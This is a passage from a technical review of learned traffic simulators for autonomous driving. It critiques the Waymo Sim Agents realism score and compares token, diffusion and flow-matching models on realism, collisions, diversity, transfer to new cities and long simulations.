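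Waymo left the old scores on the old leaderboards. The current leaderboard, still open in 2026, uses the 2025 version and allows at most three test submissions in 30 days.

### Cornelisse's experiments

Daphne Cornelisse gives the most detailed critique of the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. She credits the benchmark with treating driving as an interaction between many agents and comparing distributions instead of exact paths. Her main objection is that half the weight goes to two yes-or-no features, so rare failures count for more than the ordinary driving that makes up most of every rollout.

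One test used scenes with no recorded collisions or departures from the road, and copied each logged trajectory 32 times to make the rollouts. These copies scored 0.82, while a random policy scored 0.454. Marking one collision in every rollout, without changing the movements, cut the score to 0.57. This drop of 0.25 is the entire weight of the collision feature. Marking many collisions in a single rollout barely changed the score, because the program records only whether an agent collided at some point, not how often or how severely. With the other 31 rollouts still free of collisions, the loss is at most 0.25/32, or 0.008.

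Pooling also removes the order of events. In the earlier example, a car drove for four seconds and then waited for four. A simulated car that waited first and then drove would get the same speed score, even if the light had turned red by the time it drove through. The red-light feature now catches that mistake, but a simulated driver who brakes for a pedestrian three seconds too late may still match the recorded mix of speeds. Cornelisse adds that a small change in a value can cause a large jump in its likelihood, because the program doesn't smooth the histograms between buckets.

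Next she looked for errors in the recordings. In 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes, 4.2% of the logged trajectories contained an apparent collision and 16.3% an apparent departure from the road. She counted only agents that Waymo had selected for prediction, whose tracks tend to be cleaner. Because the data record ordinary driving, she thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, such as boxes drawn slightly too large or slightly out of place. The off-road figure is harder to interpret because it could include real movements, such as turning into a driveway missing from the map.

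Ahmadi and colleagues' SMART model has a collision rate of 5.67% and an off-road rate of 15.14%, close to the rates Cornelisse found in the recordings. The match is only approximate because the samples and counting rules may differ. Still, much of what looks like bad driving in these models may be accurately copied from flawed data.

In her last experiment, she took the logged trajectories and set every collision and off-road marker to "no", as if the humans had driven exactly as they did but without mistakes. The score was only 0.72, compared with about 0.82 for the unaltered copy. She notes that 0.72 would place 35th out of 36 on the current leaderboard. The ranking is only a rough guide, since she used training scenes and a version without red lights.

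If each affected trajectory lost only its share of the score, the score would drop by 0.25 × (0.042 + 0.163), or about 0.05, which is half the drop she measured. The rest probably comes from how the program combines the agents in a scene, so that one mismatch can lower the score by more than one agent's share.

### Does matching a distribution answer the critique?

The benchmark is meant to test whether simulated driving matches the distribution of real driving, not to rank good drivers. A driver who never errs doesn't match that distribution. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers exist and argue that a poor planner ought to have collisions in simulation. In their view, methods that remove all crashes trim the tail of the distribution.

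*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) prefers the Sim Agents benchmark to nuPlan's measures for a similar reason. nuPlan mostly checks whether a car stays within set limits, whereas the Sim Agents score can also detect agents that follow too closely or leave unnaturally large gaps. The paper justifies the heavy weight on collisions by arguing that they are critical to safety.

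This reply deals with the flawless driver in principle, because a simulator that removes human mistakes is less realistic and should score lower. Cornelisse concedes in a footnote that the benchmark's designers framed it this way. She answers that simulated agents are engineering tools, so developers also need to control them and find out why they fail, which is difficult when very different behaviours get the same score.

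The reply doesn't cover labelling errors, because a box drawn in the wrong place isn't part of the distribution of human driving. It also doesn't cover timing or severity, because the score ignores the distributions of real drivers' reaction times and real crash speeds.

The score can also favour a simulator that matches real driving less closely. Suppose that in one kind of situation 1 real driver in 100 crashes, and nothing in the first second shows which one. A simulator with the right crash rate has an average collision likelihood of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.980. A simulator that never produces a crash scores higher, with 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.990, because the benchmark averages likelihoods across scenes. Averaging their logarithms would favour the right rate.

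A model therefore scores higher for reproducing recorded collisions that it can predict, for example because two boxes already overlap at the start, but not for producing the right number of unpredictable crashes. Labelling errors seem more likely to be predictable than real accidents, so on collisions the score may reward nearly the opposite of what its designers intended. The motion and distance features have less of this problem, because the program averages logarithms over time before it combines scenes.

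Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and departures from the road as separate pass-or-fail conditions. Cornelisse also proposes comparing when things happen as well as how often, smoothing the histograms, and measuring how drivers coordinate, such as the gaps they accept and when they yield. Pass-or-fail conditions would suit a planner, but in a simulator they would rule out the human errors that Montali and colleagues want to keep. Reporting the pass-or-fail results separately from the other measures would serve both uses.

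### Other ways to compare with human driving

Some researchers have moved towards judging safety alone. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites the flawless-driver result as a reason to treat the Sim Agents score as secondary. Its main measure is the share of generated scenes that are valid, meaning consistent and physically plausible. This helps catch broken scenes, but the paper's method deliberately suppresses collisions, so it is bound to score better on it. A scene can also be valid without resembling human traffic.

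*Bridging Local Observation* keeps the benchmark, which covers only selected agents, and adds two sets of measures that cover every moving agent. One compares distributions of behaviour, and the other counts abnormal events.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving*, come closer to measuring coordination. For each encounter at a junction, they find the period in which a driver adjusts speed for another vehicle. They record the time to collision and the relative speed at the start and end of that period, and how long it lasts. They then compare the real and generated distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

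JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

where KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, averaged over samples from P. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and ln 2, or 0.69, when they don't overlap at all. If real drivers give way half the time and simulated ones always do, it is 0.22.

In encounters where something blocked the driver's view, SMART's divergence was 0.136 for the initial time to collision but 0.526 for the length of the adjustment. So a path can look right even when the driver's reaction is too long or too short. The comparison isn't a fair test of SMART, though, because Hu and colleagues gave it placeholder map inputs. Their own model did better on all five measures, but they had trained it with those measures as rewards. Since the method pools encounters, it also can't show whether each reaction happened in the right situation.

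*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained next-token model as its reference for human driving. The model gives a probability for every action an agent takes, so it can assess a whole sequence in situations that nobody recorded. But this measures similarity to the reference model, including its errors, so it can't show where that model is wrong about human driving.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, put one simulated car among replayed human traffic and count the collisions it causes. They count a collision as the car's fault if the other road user was in front of it and the car was moving towards them, which excludes most cases where a replayed car drives into it from behind. They tested cars trained by self-play, in which a program learns by driving among copies of itself, with about 30 minutes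 of human driving data to keep its driving close to human habits. These cars caused collisions in 0.7% of scenes, against 1.6% for a SMART model trained with CAT-K, but the SMART model had the higher realism score, 0.755 to 0.725. The collision rate measures competence and the realism score measures similarity to recorded traffic, so neither can replace the other.

The same study grades collisions by the change in the car's velocity at impact:

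Δv = [m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)] × (1 + e) × closing speed

Here m₁ is the mass of the car, m₂ is the mass of whatever it hits, and e, set at 0.1, allows for a slight bounce. If two equally heavy cars collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each has a Δv of 5.5 m/s. Δv measures crash severity, which the Sim Agents score does not, but only for the simulated car. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the car's Δv is about 0.5 m/s, so a crash that could kill the pedestrian has a Δv as low as that of a minor bump in a car park.

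Cornelisse and colleagues also split the distance from the logged trajectory into its parts along and across the route, which plain ADE combines. Without any human data, the self-play cars were off by an average of 13.3 m along the route but only 2.4 m across it, because they followed roughly human paths much too fast. With 30 minutes of human data, the errors fell to 5.6 m and 1.3 m. The researchers caution that replayed and rule-based traffic are only proxies for people, and that it remains unknown how well such results carry over to real roads.

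### Asking people

Human judges can notice things that formulas don't measure. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) showed 12 videos to 51 people with backgrounds in transport engineering or related fields. The videos showed behaviour from the default controller of the driving simulator CARLA, behaviour generated by the paper's method, or real trajectories. The researchers excluded seven participants whose answers suggested inattention or bias. The generated videos averaged ratings of 3.96 to 4.08, which the paper interprets as nearly equivalent to real interactions. Specialists may look for different things than ordinary drivers do, and watching a video is different from having to react.

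*Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) asked drivers to judge a car they had just interacted with. Two driving simulators shared one scene, in which a human driver went straight while another car turned left across their path. Either a second person or the paper's model controlled the turning car. Afterwards, the first driver guessed which it had been and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The test was double-blind, and the paper reports that the model came close to real drivers. An earlier study, *Towards human-compatible autonomous car* (2022), asked passengers in a real car after each stretch of road whether a human or an AI had been driving, with "not sure" as a third option.

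These methods test how a single car or encounter looks to a person. They can't easily check how often each behavior occurs, which matters just as much in a simulator. A driver who pulls out too early looks human in a single video, and a judge can't tell from that video whether the model produces such drivers ten times as often as real traffic does.

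## How closely the generators match human driving

On the Sim Agents benchmark, the best models now score within a few hundredths of a copied recording, and the highest-scoring one doesn't use motion tokens. It is hard to tell from the rankings how much the choice of tokens matters, because the models also differ in training and sampling.

### Scores by version

The table groups scores by version of the metric. *BehaviorGPT* (2024), which won that year's challenge, generates traffic step by step but outputs continuous positions. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds matched token and continuous models to compare the two. DecompGAIL fine-tunes SMART with a reward from a second network, which is trained to distinguish simulated from recorded behaviour.

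| Metric version | Model | Type of output | Overall | Speed and acceleration | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, original | MVTE | Continuous mixture | 0.517 | – | – | – |
| 2023, original | Trajeglish | Tokens | 0.534 | – | – | – |
| 2023, corrected | MVTE | Continuous mixture | 0.6448 | 0.4202 | 0.7666 | 0.8387 |
| 2023, corrected | Trajeglish | Tokens | 0.6451 | 0.4166 | 0.7845 | 0.8216 |
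| 2023, corrected | SMART, 7 million parameters | Tokens | 0.6587 | 0.4190 | 0.8014 | 0.8523 |
| 2024 | VBD | Diffusion | 0.7200 | 0.4169 | 0.7819 | 0.8137 |
| 2024 | MVTE | Continuous mixture | 0.7302 | 0.4503 | 0.7706 | 0.8381 |
| 2024 | BehaviorGPT | Continuous mixture | 0.7473 | 0.4333 | 0.7997 | 0.8593 |
| 2024 | SMART, 7 million parameters | Tokens | 0.7591 | 0.4759 | 0.8039 | 0.8632 |
| 2024 | SMART, 101 million parameters | Tokens | 0.7614 | 0.4786 | 0.8066 | 0.8648 |
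| 2024 | UniMM, token version | Tokens | 0.7621 | 0.4877 | 0.8052 | 0.8634 |
| 2024 | UniMM, best version | Continuous mixture | 0.7684 | 0.4913 | 0.8101 | 0.8730 |
| 2025 | SMART | Tokens | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |
| 2025 | UniMM | Continuous mixture | 0.7829 | 0.4914 | 0.8089 | 0.9161 |
| 2025 | MDG | Diffusion | 0.7844 | 0.4928 | 0.8099 | 0.9183 |
| 2025 | SMART with CAT-K | Tokens | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 |
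| 2025 | TrajTok | Tokens | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 |
| 2025 | SMART-R1 | Tokens | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| 2025 | DecompGAIL | Tokens | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| 2025 | AutoWorld | Diffusion | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| 2025 | Flow-ERD | Flow matching | 0.7878 | 0.5062 | 0.8110 | 0.9190 |

The scores for the original metric come from Philion and colleagues. The other scores come from Wu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues, and *AutoWorld*.

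Trajeglish's early lead over MVTE, which looked like good evidence for tokens, shrank from 0.017 under the original metric to 0.0003 under the corrected one. In 2024 SMART was clearly ahead of the older continuous models and of VBD. Under the 2025 version, the ranking mixes output types, with flow matching and diffusion in the top two places.

DecompGAIL has the best interaction score, TrajTok the best map score, and Flow-ERD the best score for speed and acceleration. Flow-ERD's total score is 0.0064 higher than SMART's. About two thirds of that difference comes from speed and acceleration, even though they make up only a fifth of the total's weight.

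Some papers mix scores from different versions. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists VBD's 2024 score of 0.7200 beside SMART-R1's 2025 score, which makes VBD look further behind than it was. Ahmadi and colleagues convert older results to the 2025 weights by assuming that every model had a perfect red-light score. SMART's actual red-light score is about 0.98 and the feature has a weight of 0.05, so the assumption adds about 0.001 to its converted total.

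### Compared with a copied recording

The corrected 2023 metric gives the clearest comparison with copied recordings. Montali and colleagues used it to measure a score of 0.722 for the copies, and SMART scored 0.659, or 91% of that. Grouped into the same three categories, the copies' feature scores are about 0.49 for speed and acceleration, 0.86 for interaction and 0.92 for the map. SMART reaches 86% of the copies' score for speed and acceleration, its weakest category, and 93% for each of the other two.

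Only rough estimates of the copied recording's score are available for the 2025 version. They put it at about 0.81 or 0.82, which is 0.02 to 0.03 above Flow-ERD. SMART-R1's results suggest that most of the remaining points are in collisions, road-keeping and red lights, where perfect scores would add 0.019 to its total. But a copied recording gets full marks on such features partly because it repeats every labelling error.

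Scores vary widely between scenes. In the R1Sim study, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a SMART model averaged about 0.90 on its highest-scoring 2% of scenes and about 0.54 on its lowest-scoring 2%. Part of this spread is luck, because even a very good model scores lower when the real driver did something unusual. But R1Sim's training improved scores on the low-scoring scenes by 0.020, compared with 0.008 on the high-scoring ones, so some of the shortfall came from the model.

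### Collisions and departures from the road

Collision rates are easier to understand than likelihoods, but papers seldom report a human rate alongside the simulated one. The best available comparison is with Cornelisse's count of apparent errors in the recordings.

| Traffic | Collisions, % | Off-road, % | Red-light violations, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, measured by Ahmadi and colleagues | 5.67 | 15.14 | – |
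| SMART, measured in *Bridging Local Observation* | 5.5 | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| SMART with CAT-K, measured in *Bridging Local Observation* | 4.7 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Recorded traffic, counted by Cornelisse | 4.2 | 16.3 | – |

The similar rates don't show that the models drive as safely as people, because most of the recorded collisions are probably labelling errors. If CAT-K's model reproduced all of those errors and the remaining half a percentage point of its collision rate consisted of genuine crashes, each agent would crash about once every 27 minutes of driving, far more often than any ordinary driver does. The half point is uncertain because the counts come from different samples, and the comparison is too coarse to detect a crash rate that would be alarming on a real road.

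Collision rates also depend heavily on which scenes and agents a study includes. *Apollo World* (2026) reports a collision rate of 1.51% on its own evaluation set. Reinforcement learning cut this to 0.60%, while the average distance from the recording over four seconds rose from 0.74 m to 0.78 m. On nuPlan, *AutoWorld* reports an 8% collision rate for its own model and 24% to 37% for six other generators, most of them diffusion models.

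In most of these tests the model drives every car. *AutoWorld* also tested the model with a separate planner driving one car. That car hit other agents in 10% of cases with a rule-based planner and 13% with a learned one. For Nexus, an earlier diffusion model, the rates were 35% and 38%. The planner may have caused some of these collisions, and there is no human collision rate for comparison.

### Drivers who react to things the model can't see

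Some unrealistic behaviour may come from the recordings. *Bridging Local Observation* gives the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car can't see. The data include the braking but not the obstacle, so a model trained on them can learn to stop when nothing is in the way.

The paper's remedy changes how the traffic model samples tokens, without changing the model itself. A second network, trained on the model's failures, scores each candidate token from 0 to 1 by how reasonable the resulting scene looks. The program multiplies the token's probability by exp(βR), where R is the score and β sets the strength of the correction, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The paper reports 31% fewer collisions and 33% fewer traffic violations. Replacing the second network with hand-written driving rules worked less well. The rules cut CAT-K's collision rate from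 4.7% to 4.2% but lowered realism from 0.7647 to 0.7611.

A drop in failures doesn't prove that hidden causes were the problem, since any good filter would reduce failures. *AutoWorld* offers a more direct test because it adds data from lidar, the laser scanner on the recording car. In the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden agents, a diffusion model that had only trajectories and a map collided in 58% of cases, while a similar model with lidar data collided in 43%. AutoWorld's rate was 15%, but its sampling also steers away from collisions, so not all of that improvement comes from better information.

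### Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists

The published comparisons give one score for all agents together, so they can't show whether a model imitates drivers better than it imitates pedestrians. It is reasonable to expect that it does, because only 16% of the Waymo scenes contain a cyclist, and two of the benchmark's ten features, time to collision and red lights, apply only to vehicles.

The automatic checks are also less reliable for pedestrians and cyclists, who legitimately use pavements and travel close together. The checks can wrongly count this as leaving the road or colliding, so an off-road rate that covers all agents can include normal pavement use as well as bad driving. Hwang and colleagues left both groups out when they tested whether varied behaviour was also valid.

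Hwang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much the type of agent matters. Their standard model, in which only pedestrians can move sideways, scored 0.7836 on a 4% sample of the validation scenes. The score was 0.7823 when every agent could move sideways and 0.7824 when none could. These differences are about as large as the sampling error for so few scenes, although all three versions ran on the same scenes. Modeling the movement of a whole class of road user slightly wrong apparently lowers the score very little.

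### Do tokens cause the gains?

Like SMART, BehaviorGPT generates traffic step by step with a transformer. It groups an agent's states into short stretches called patches and predicts the next patch from the earlier ones. Its developers argue that predicting only the next tenth of a second teaches a model little about longer interactions, because the next state is nearly always close to the last one. The benchmark version has 3 million parameters and predicts one second at a time, as a mixture of 16 continuous options.

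SMART scored 0.0118 higher in 2024, and nearly three quarters of that difference came from speed and acceleration. But SMART also had more than twice as many parameters, 1,024 options instead of 16, and different training data, so the result can't show which of these mattered.

Lin and colleagues set out to separate them. They start from the observation that a token model is a special kind of mixture model:

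p(Y | X) = Σₖ q(k | X) mₖ(Y | X)

Here X is the scene and its history, Y is an agent's next stretch of movement, q(k | X) is the probability of option k, and mₖ describes the paths in that option. Each option in a token model is one fixed path, whereas the network in a continuous mixture can adjust the path to suit the scene. Lin and colleagues call a fixed starting path an anchor, so a token is an anchor that the network can't adjust.

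Lin and colleagues also noticed that rolling matching introduces small errors into the history used to train a token model, and that the training targets correct these errors. Continuous models usually train on the exact recording, so they have no such errors to correct. To train them to make similar corrections, Lin and colleagues replaced the recorded history with the model's own closest predictions. They call the results closed-loop samples, though these stay much closer to the recording than a free rollout would.

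The central experiment used 2,048 anchors for each type of agent, half-second predictions and about 4 million parameters:

| Training history | Fixed tokens | Adjustable anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recording | 0.6666 | 0.7361 |
| Rebuilt, with small errors | 0.7591 | 0.7674 |

Replacing the exact recorded history with a rebuilt one raised the score by 0.093 for tokens and 0.031 for adjustable anchors. Tokens did much worse than the continuous version with the exact recording, presumably because the network had not been exposed to the rounding errors that its own tokens produce. With rebuilt histories, tokens scored only 0.008 lower.

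The experiment used a fifth of the data for training and 150 scenes for testing. The sampling error on that many scenes is roughly 0.005, so the last difference could be due to chance. But the difference remained at full scale, where the token version scored 0.7621 on the complete test set and the version with adjustable anchors scored 0.7675. Adjusting the anchors added almost no training time.

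Having several options matters more than whether they are fixed. With rebuilt histories and half-second predictions, a continuous model with one option scored 0.708 and a similar one with six scored 0.740. Adding more options kept helping when the model had anchors. Without them, going from six options to 16 made the traffic worse, probably because the best option is hard to identify when the network's own predictions keep changing. The most useful thing about a vocabulary may be that it gives the network a stable list to choose from.

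Predicting further ahead can partly make up for unrealistic training histories. With exact recordings as training histories and 2,048 adjustable anchors, extending the prediction from half a second to four seconds raised the score from 0.736 to 0.757, even though the simulator used only the first half second of each prediction. With rebuilt histories, the same change added about 0.001.

Lin and colleagues first tried to combine the two by choosing each piece of rebuilt history based on a comparison with the next four seconds of the recording. This leaked information about the future into the history, and the network learned to rely on that instead of predicting what other drivers would do. For a model with six options, the interaction score fell from 0.805 to 0.775. Matching only the next half second fixed the problem and raised the overall score from 0.738 to 0.762.

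Flow-ERD allows a second comparison at similar size, because it processes the scene with a SMART-style network and has about 7 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.7845 on the 2025 test set, against 0.7814 for SMART and 0.7852 for TrajTok. Replacing SMART's vocabulary with TrajTok's and changing the loss therefore raised the score slightly more than abandoning tokens did. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the continuous model and SMART with RoaD, which trains on sampled rollouts close to the recording. On the validation sample, the continuous model then scored 0.7856 and SMART 0.7847.

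Using discrete tokens probably doesn't in itself make traffic more realistic, and may make it slightly less so. Token models did well early on because they had many options to choose from and were trained on histories that contained their own rounding errors. They still need far fewer network passes than Flow-ERD.

The value of step-by-step generation is harder to isolate, because all of Lin and colleagues' models update every half second and the leading diffusion models also replan during a rollout. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* scored 0.7145 under the 2025 version with open-loop sampling, and links its shortfall in collisions and road-keeping to errors that build up over the eight seconds. This suggests that regular updates help, but the model differs from the leaders in too many other ways to be sure. A fair test would use one trained network and vary only how often it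 updates. SceneDiffuser's score fell when it replanned more often, so updating more often isn't enough without suitable training.

### What a difference of 0.001 can mean

The top three entries in the 2025 challenge scored within 0.0004 of each other, and the top 12 within 0.0041, according to the TrajTok report by Zhang and colleagues. Many of these entries are variants of the same small SMART network.

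A difference as small as 0.001 can reflect a real change in behaviour. Collisions have a weight of 0.25, so cutting the simulated collision rate by 0.4 percentage points would add about 0.001 in scenes where nobody actually crashed. In *Bridging Local Observation*, CAT-K's model had 15% fewer collisions than SMART, but its overall score was only 0.0017 higher.

It is also larger than the error from the choice of scenes. Each model's score on a full set has a standard error of about 0.0003, so the difference between two models has a standard error of at most about 0.0004, and less if both do poorly on the same scenes. A lead of 0.001 is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of test scenes, but a lead of 0.0003 easily could.

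Other sources of variation matter more. CAT-K's 2024 test score is 0.7702 in the original paper and 0.7687 in Wang, Chen and colleagues' comparison. Two entries called SMART-tiny-RLFT in the 2025 challenge table scored 0.7815 and 0.7780. Sampling from 32 tokens instead of five raised one SMART model's validation score by 0.011, more than the gap between SMART and Flow-ERD in 2025. A new method can therefore beat an old one by 0.001 because its developers tuned it more carefully.

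Repeated training runs would help to separate these effects, but few papers report them. Wang, Chen and colleagues averaged five runs and give spreads of 0.01 to 0.03 without a unit. If those spreads were on the same scale as the scores, they would be large enough to obscure nearly every difference in the study. They are more likely percentage points, which would make them 0.0001 to 0.0003 on the scores' scale.

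Developers also tune their models to the benchmark, most directly by using its score as a training reward, as Pei and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues do. Waymo caps test submissions, which limits trial and error on the test set but not on the validation scenes.

Hwang and colleagues show that such tuning can reduce diversity, which they measured as the average distance between pairs of rollouts of the same scene, scaled for each type of agent. Unlike the realism score, this measure doesn't depend on the recorded future.

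| Model | Realism score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 0.166 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7842 | 0.149 |
| SMART with RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 0.151 |
| SMART with DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 0.142 |
| Flow-ERD before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.186 |
| Flow-ERD, fine-tuned for realism | 0.7876 | 0.168 |
| Flow-ERD, with a small reward for variety | 0.7869 | 0.183 |

Every fine-tuning method raised the realism score and made the rollouts less varied. The last two rows show this trade-off most clearly. Accepting a realism score 0.0007 lower made Flow-ERD's traffic about 9% more varied and brought back rare U-turns in one scene. Hwang and colleagues still submitted the less varied version because the leaderboard doesn't measure diversity.

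More diversity isn't always better, because cars that drift off course also add to it. To check for this, Hwang and colleagues counted no diversity from any vehicle that collided or moved on or off the road, and most of the added diversity remained. They could not compare it with the diversity of human driving, because each scene has only one recorded future. Rahmani and colleagues note that the field hasn't agreed on what realistic simulation means in practice. A lead of 0.001 means little if it disappears when diversity is included in the score.

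## Other cities, longer simulations and rare events

The scores so far come from eight-second futures recorded in the same cities as the training data. People who test self-driving cars also want to simulate cities where nobody has recorded traffic, trips that last several minutes, and crashes, which hardly appear in the data.

### Moving to another dataset

Wu and colleagues trained SMART only on nuPlan, whose recordings come from the United States and Singapore, and ran it on Waymo scenes without retraining. The two datasets cover no common streets. These are the results on the 2024 benchmark:

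| Training data | Realism score | Speed and acceleration | Interaction | Map | minADE, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.7591 | 0.4759 | 0.8039 | 0.8632 | 1.41 |
| nuPlan | 0.7210 | 0.4311 | 0.7806 | 0.8099 | 2.57 |

The drop of 0.038 is about three times SMART's lead over BehaviorGPT. It leaves the transferred model with about the same score as VBD, which was trained on Waymo data.

Unfamiliar streets are only part of the reason. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score on speed and acceleration to the difference in how accurately the two datasets record positions and headings. One pass of further training on Waymo data raised the interaction and map scores slightly above those of the model trained on Waymo from the start, but closed only about 40% of the gap in speed and acceleration.

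SMART's road tokens helped most with transfer, as this comparison on validation scenes shows:

| Version of SMART | Interaction, trained on nuPlan | Map, trained on nuPlan | Interaction, trained on Waymo | Map, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without road tokens | 0.593 | 0.603 | 0.827 | 0.857 |
| With road tokens | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| Full version | 0.785 | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.851 |

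Noise in the motion tokens accounts for some of the remaining improvement. Training the network to predict the next piece of road then added about 0.03 to the interaction score and 0.04 to the map score. Road tokens probably help because they build every street from the same short shapes, so the network sees familiar inputs even in a new city. They also lose some fine detail, which may be why they lowered the scores of the model trained on Waymo. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmark would have removed road tokens, even though they helped more than any other feature elsewhere.

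Philion and colleagues trained Trajeglish on Waymo data and then fine-tuned it on nuScenes, a dataset about a thousandth of the size that includes Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The fine-tuned model reached a much lower prediction loss than one trained on nuScenes alone, and did so sooner. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, didn't do as well, which suggests that the model had a lot to relearn. These results show that Waymo data provide a good starting point, but the loss was measured open-loop over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether the simulated cars drive properly on the left.

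### Practising on the new city's map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses no recorded driving from the new city. Its method, NOMAD, needs only a lane map, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. To move from Boston to Singapore, it works like this:

1. Train a network to imitate recorded Boston drivers. At each step it chooses from a fixed set of changes in position and heading, much like motion tokens.
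2. Place cars and destinations on Singapore's map, with eight arrangements for each of 3,200 map segments.
3. Let copies of the network drive all the cars. Each car earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. Penalise the network for moving away from the Boston version, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Boston‖new).

The penalty becomes large when an action that was likely under the Boston network becomes unlikely under the new one. The new network therefore keeps human driving habits unless they work badly on the new map.

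The tests used 800 recorded Singapore scenes. Success means reaching the place where the real driver ended up, and the realism score is adapted from the Sim Agents metric.

| Driver | Success | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston network, unchanged | 42% | 0.680 |
| Network trained to imitate 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, rounded to the available actions | 88% | 0.806 |

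NOMAD's ranges cover different stages of training, and a little more success comes with slightly less realism. Most of the improvement came from keeping cars on the road, as the share of attempts that failed with a car off the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. In the reverse transfer, from Singapore to Boston, the network trained in Singapore kept to the left, and in one scene two of its cars met head-on after 3.6 seconds. After NOMAD's training, the cars in that scene kept to the right.

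The results depended on both the map used for training and starting from a model trained on human data. The same training on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore. Training from scratch on Singapore's map, with no human data, gave an almost perfect success rate but less realistic driving.

However, the imitation networks were weak. Each learned from only eight hours of driving (3,200 nine-second clips), so a model trained on much more data might lose less performance in a new city and gain less from NOMAD. A map also can't show local customs, such as how small a gap drivers will accept, which may explain part of the remaining difference from the recorded drivers.

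### Cars that arrive and leave

The Sim Agents benchmark fixes the set of agents at the start. At 10 m/s, a car travels 300 m in half a minute and leaves most of them behind. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl, 2025) shows SMART simulations in which the streets around the self-driving car end up empty.

The InfGen model extends SMART with four control tokens that mean "add an agent", "keep this agent", "remove this agent" and "start moving". Every half second, the model samples a motion token for each agent and a token that keeps or removes it. It then adds new agents one at a time until it samples "start moving". A position token places each new agent in a cell of a grid of 3 m squares reaching 75 m from the self-driving car, and one of 120 heading tokens sets the direction it faces. The model also predicts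 the new agent's type and size.

RosettaSim, the model in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, uses a similar grid but writes new agents as a structured list. It first moves all the existing agents at once. Then a small pretrained language model, adapted to traffic, generates three tokens for each new agent: its type, its grid cell and its heading. Each token depends on those before it, so a second car's position can depend on where the first one appeared. The list ends when the model generates an end token instead of another type. If a car and a pedestrian arrive in the same step, the list might read: start, car, cell 412, 90°, pedestrian, cell 977, 225°, end.

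Under hand-written rules, the program moves a new agent to the centre of a lane if one is within 3 m, stops adding agents if the latest one overlaps another, and removes agents that leave the visible area. When it was set not to add agents, RosettaSim scored 0.7833 on the 2025 Sim Agents benchmark, compared with 0.7814 for SMART, so learning to add agents did not make its short simulations worse.

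*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) extends the diffusion model SceneDiffuser. In long simulations with SceneDiffuser, cars tended to stop moving because the model had no way to let them leave. The new model also predicts, for each agent and time step, a number for whether the agent is visible, which covers arriving, leaving and passing behind a bus. At each denoising step, the program multiplies the agent's other features by this number, so an agent that is probably absent fades gradually. A hard cut-off gave much less realistic numbers of agents. The new model also generates the traffic lights, which SceneDiffuser did not.

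### Scoring half a minute of traffic

After half a minute, few simulated agents correspond to recorded ones, so the standard score no longer works. Yang and colleagues instead cut each simulation into eight-second windows and compared them with the recordings as a whole. InfGen's number of agents was off by 8.1 on average, compared with 12.0 for SMART and 12.2 for SMART with CAT-K, and its error grew about half as fast. When they switched off arrivals and departures in every model, InfGen and SMART had almost identical overall scores (0.7432 and 0.7428). A score that ignores the number of agents can therefore fail to show that a street is emptying.

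Yang and colleagues' other measures reverse the standard benchmark's calculation. They measure how likely the simulated behaviour is under the recordings, which wrongly rewards a model for always producing the most common value. The RosettaSim paper calculates this effect for the distance at which agents appear. The most common range of distances accounts for 33.7% of recorded arrivals, so a model that always uses it scores 0.337, while one that matches the recorded distribution exactly scores only 0.157. SMART scores 0.337 because its agents can "arrive" only by crossing the edge of the visible area, which always puts them in that range.

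The RosettaSim paper instead compares the distributions of arrivals and departures, which gives a traffic-flow score. For behaviour, it compares each window with the most similar recorded scenes. On eight-second simulations, this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the standard score, against 0.74 for comparison with all the recordings. The overall score is the harmonic mean of flow and behaviour, which is low if either one is low. These are the results for 30 simulated seconds:

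| Model | Overall | Traffic flow | Behaviour | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfGen | 0.7290 | 0.7637 | 0.6973 | 0.8461 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7381 | 0.7191 | 0.7581 | 0.9602 |
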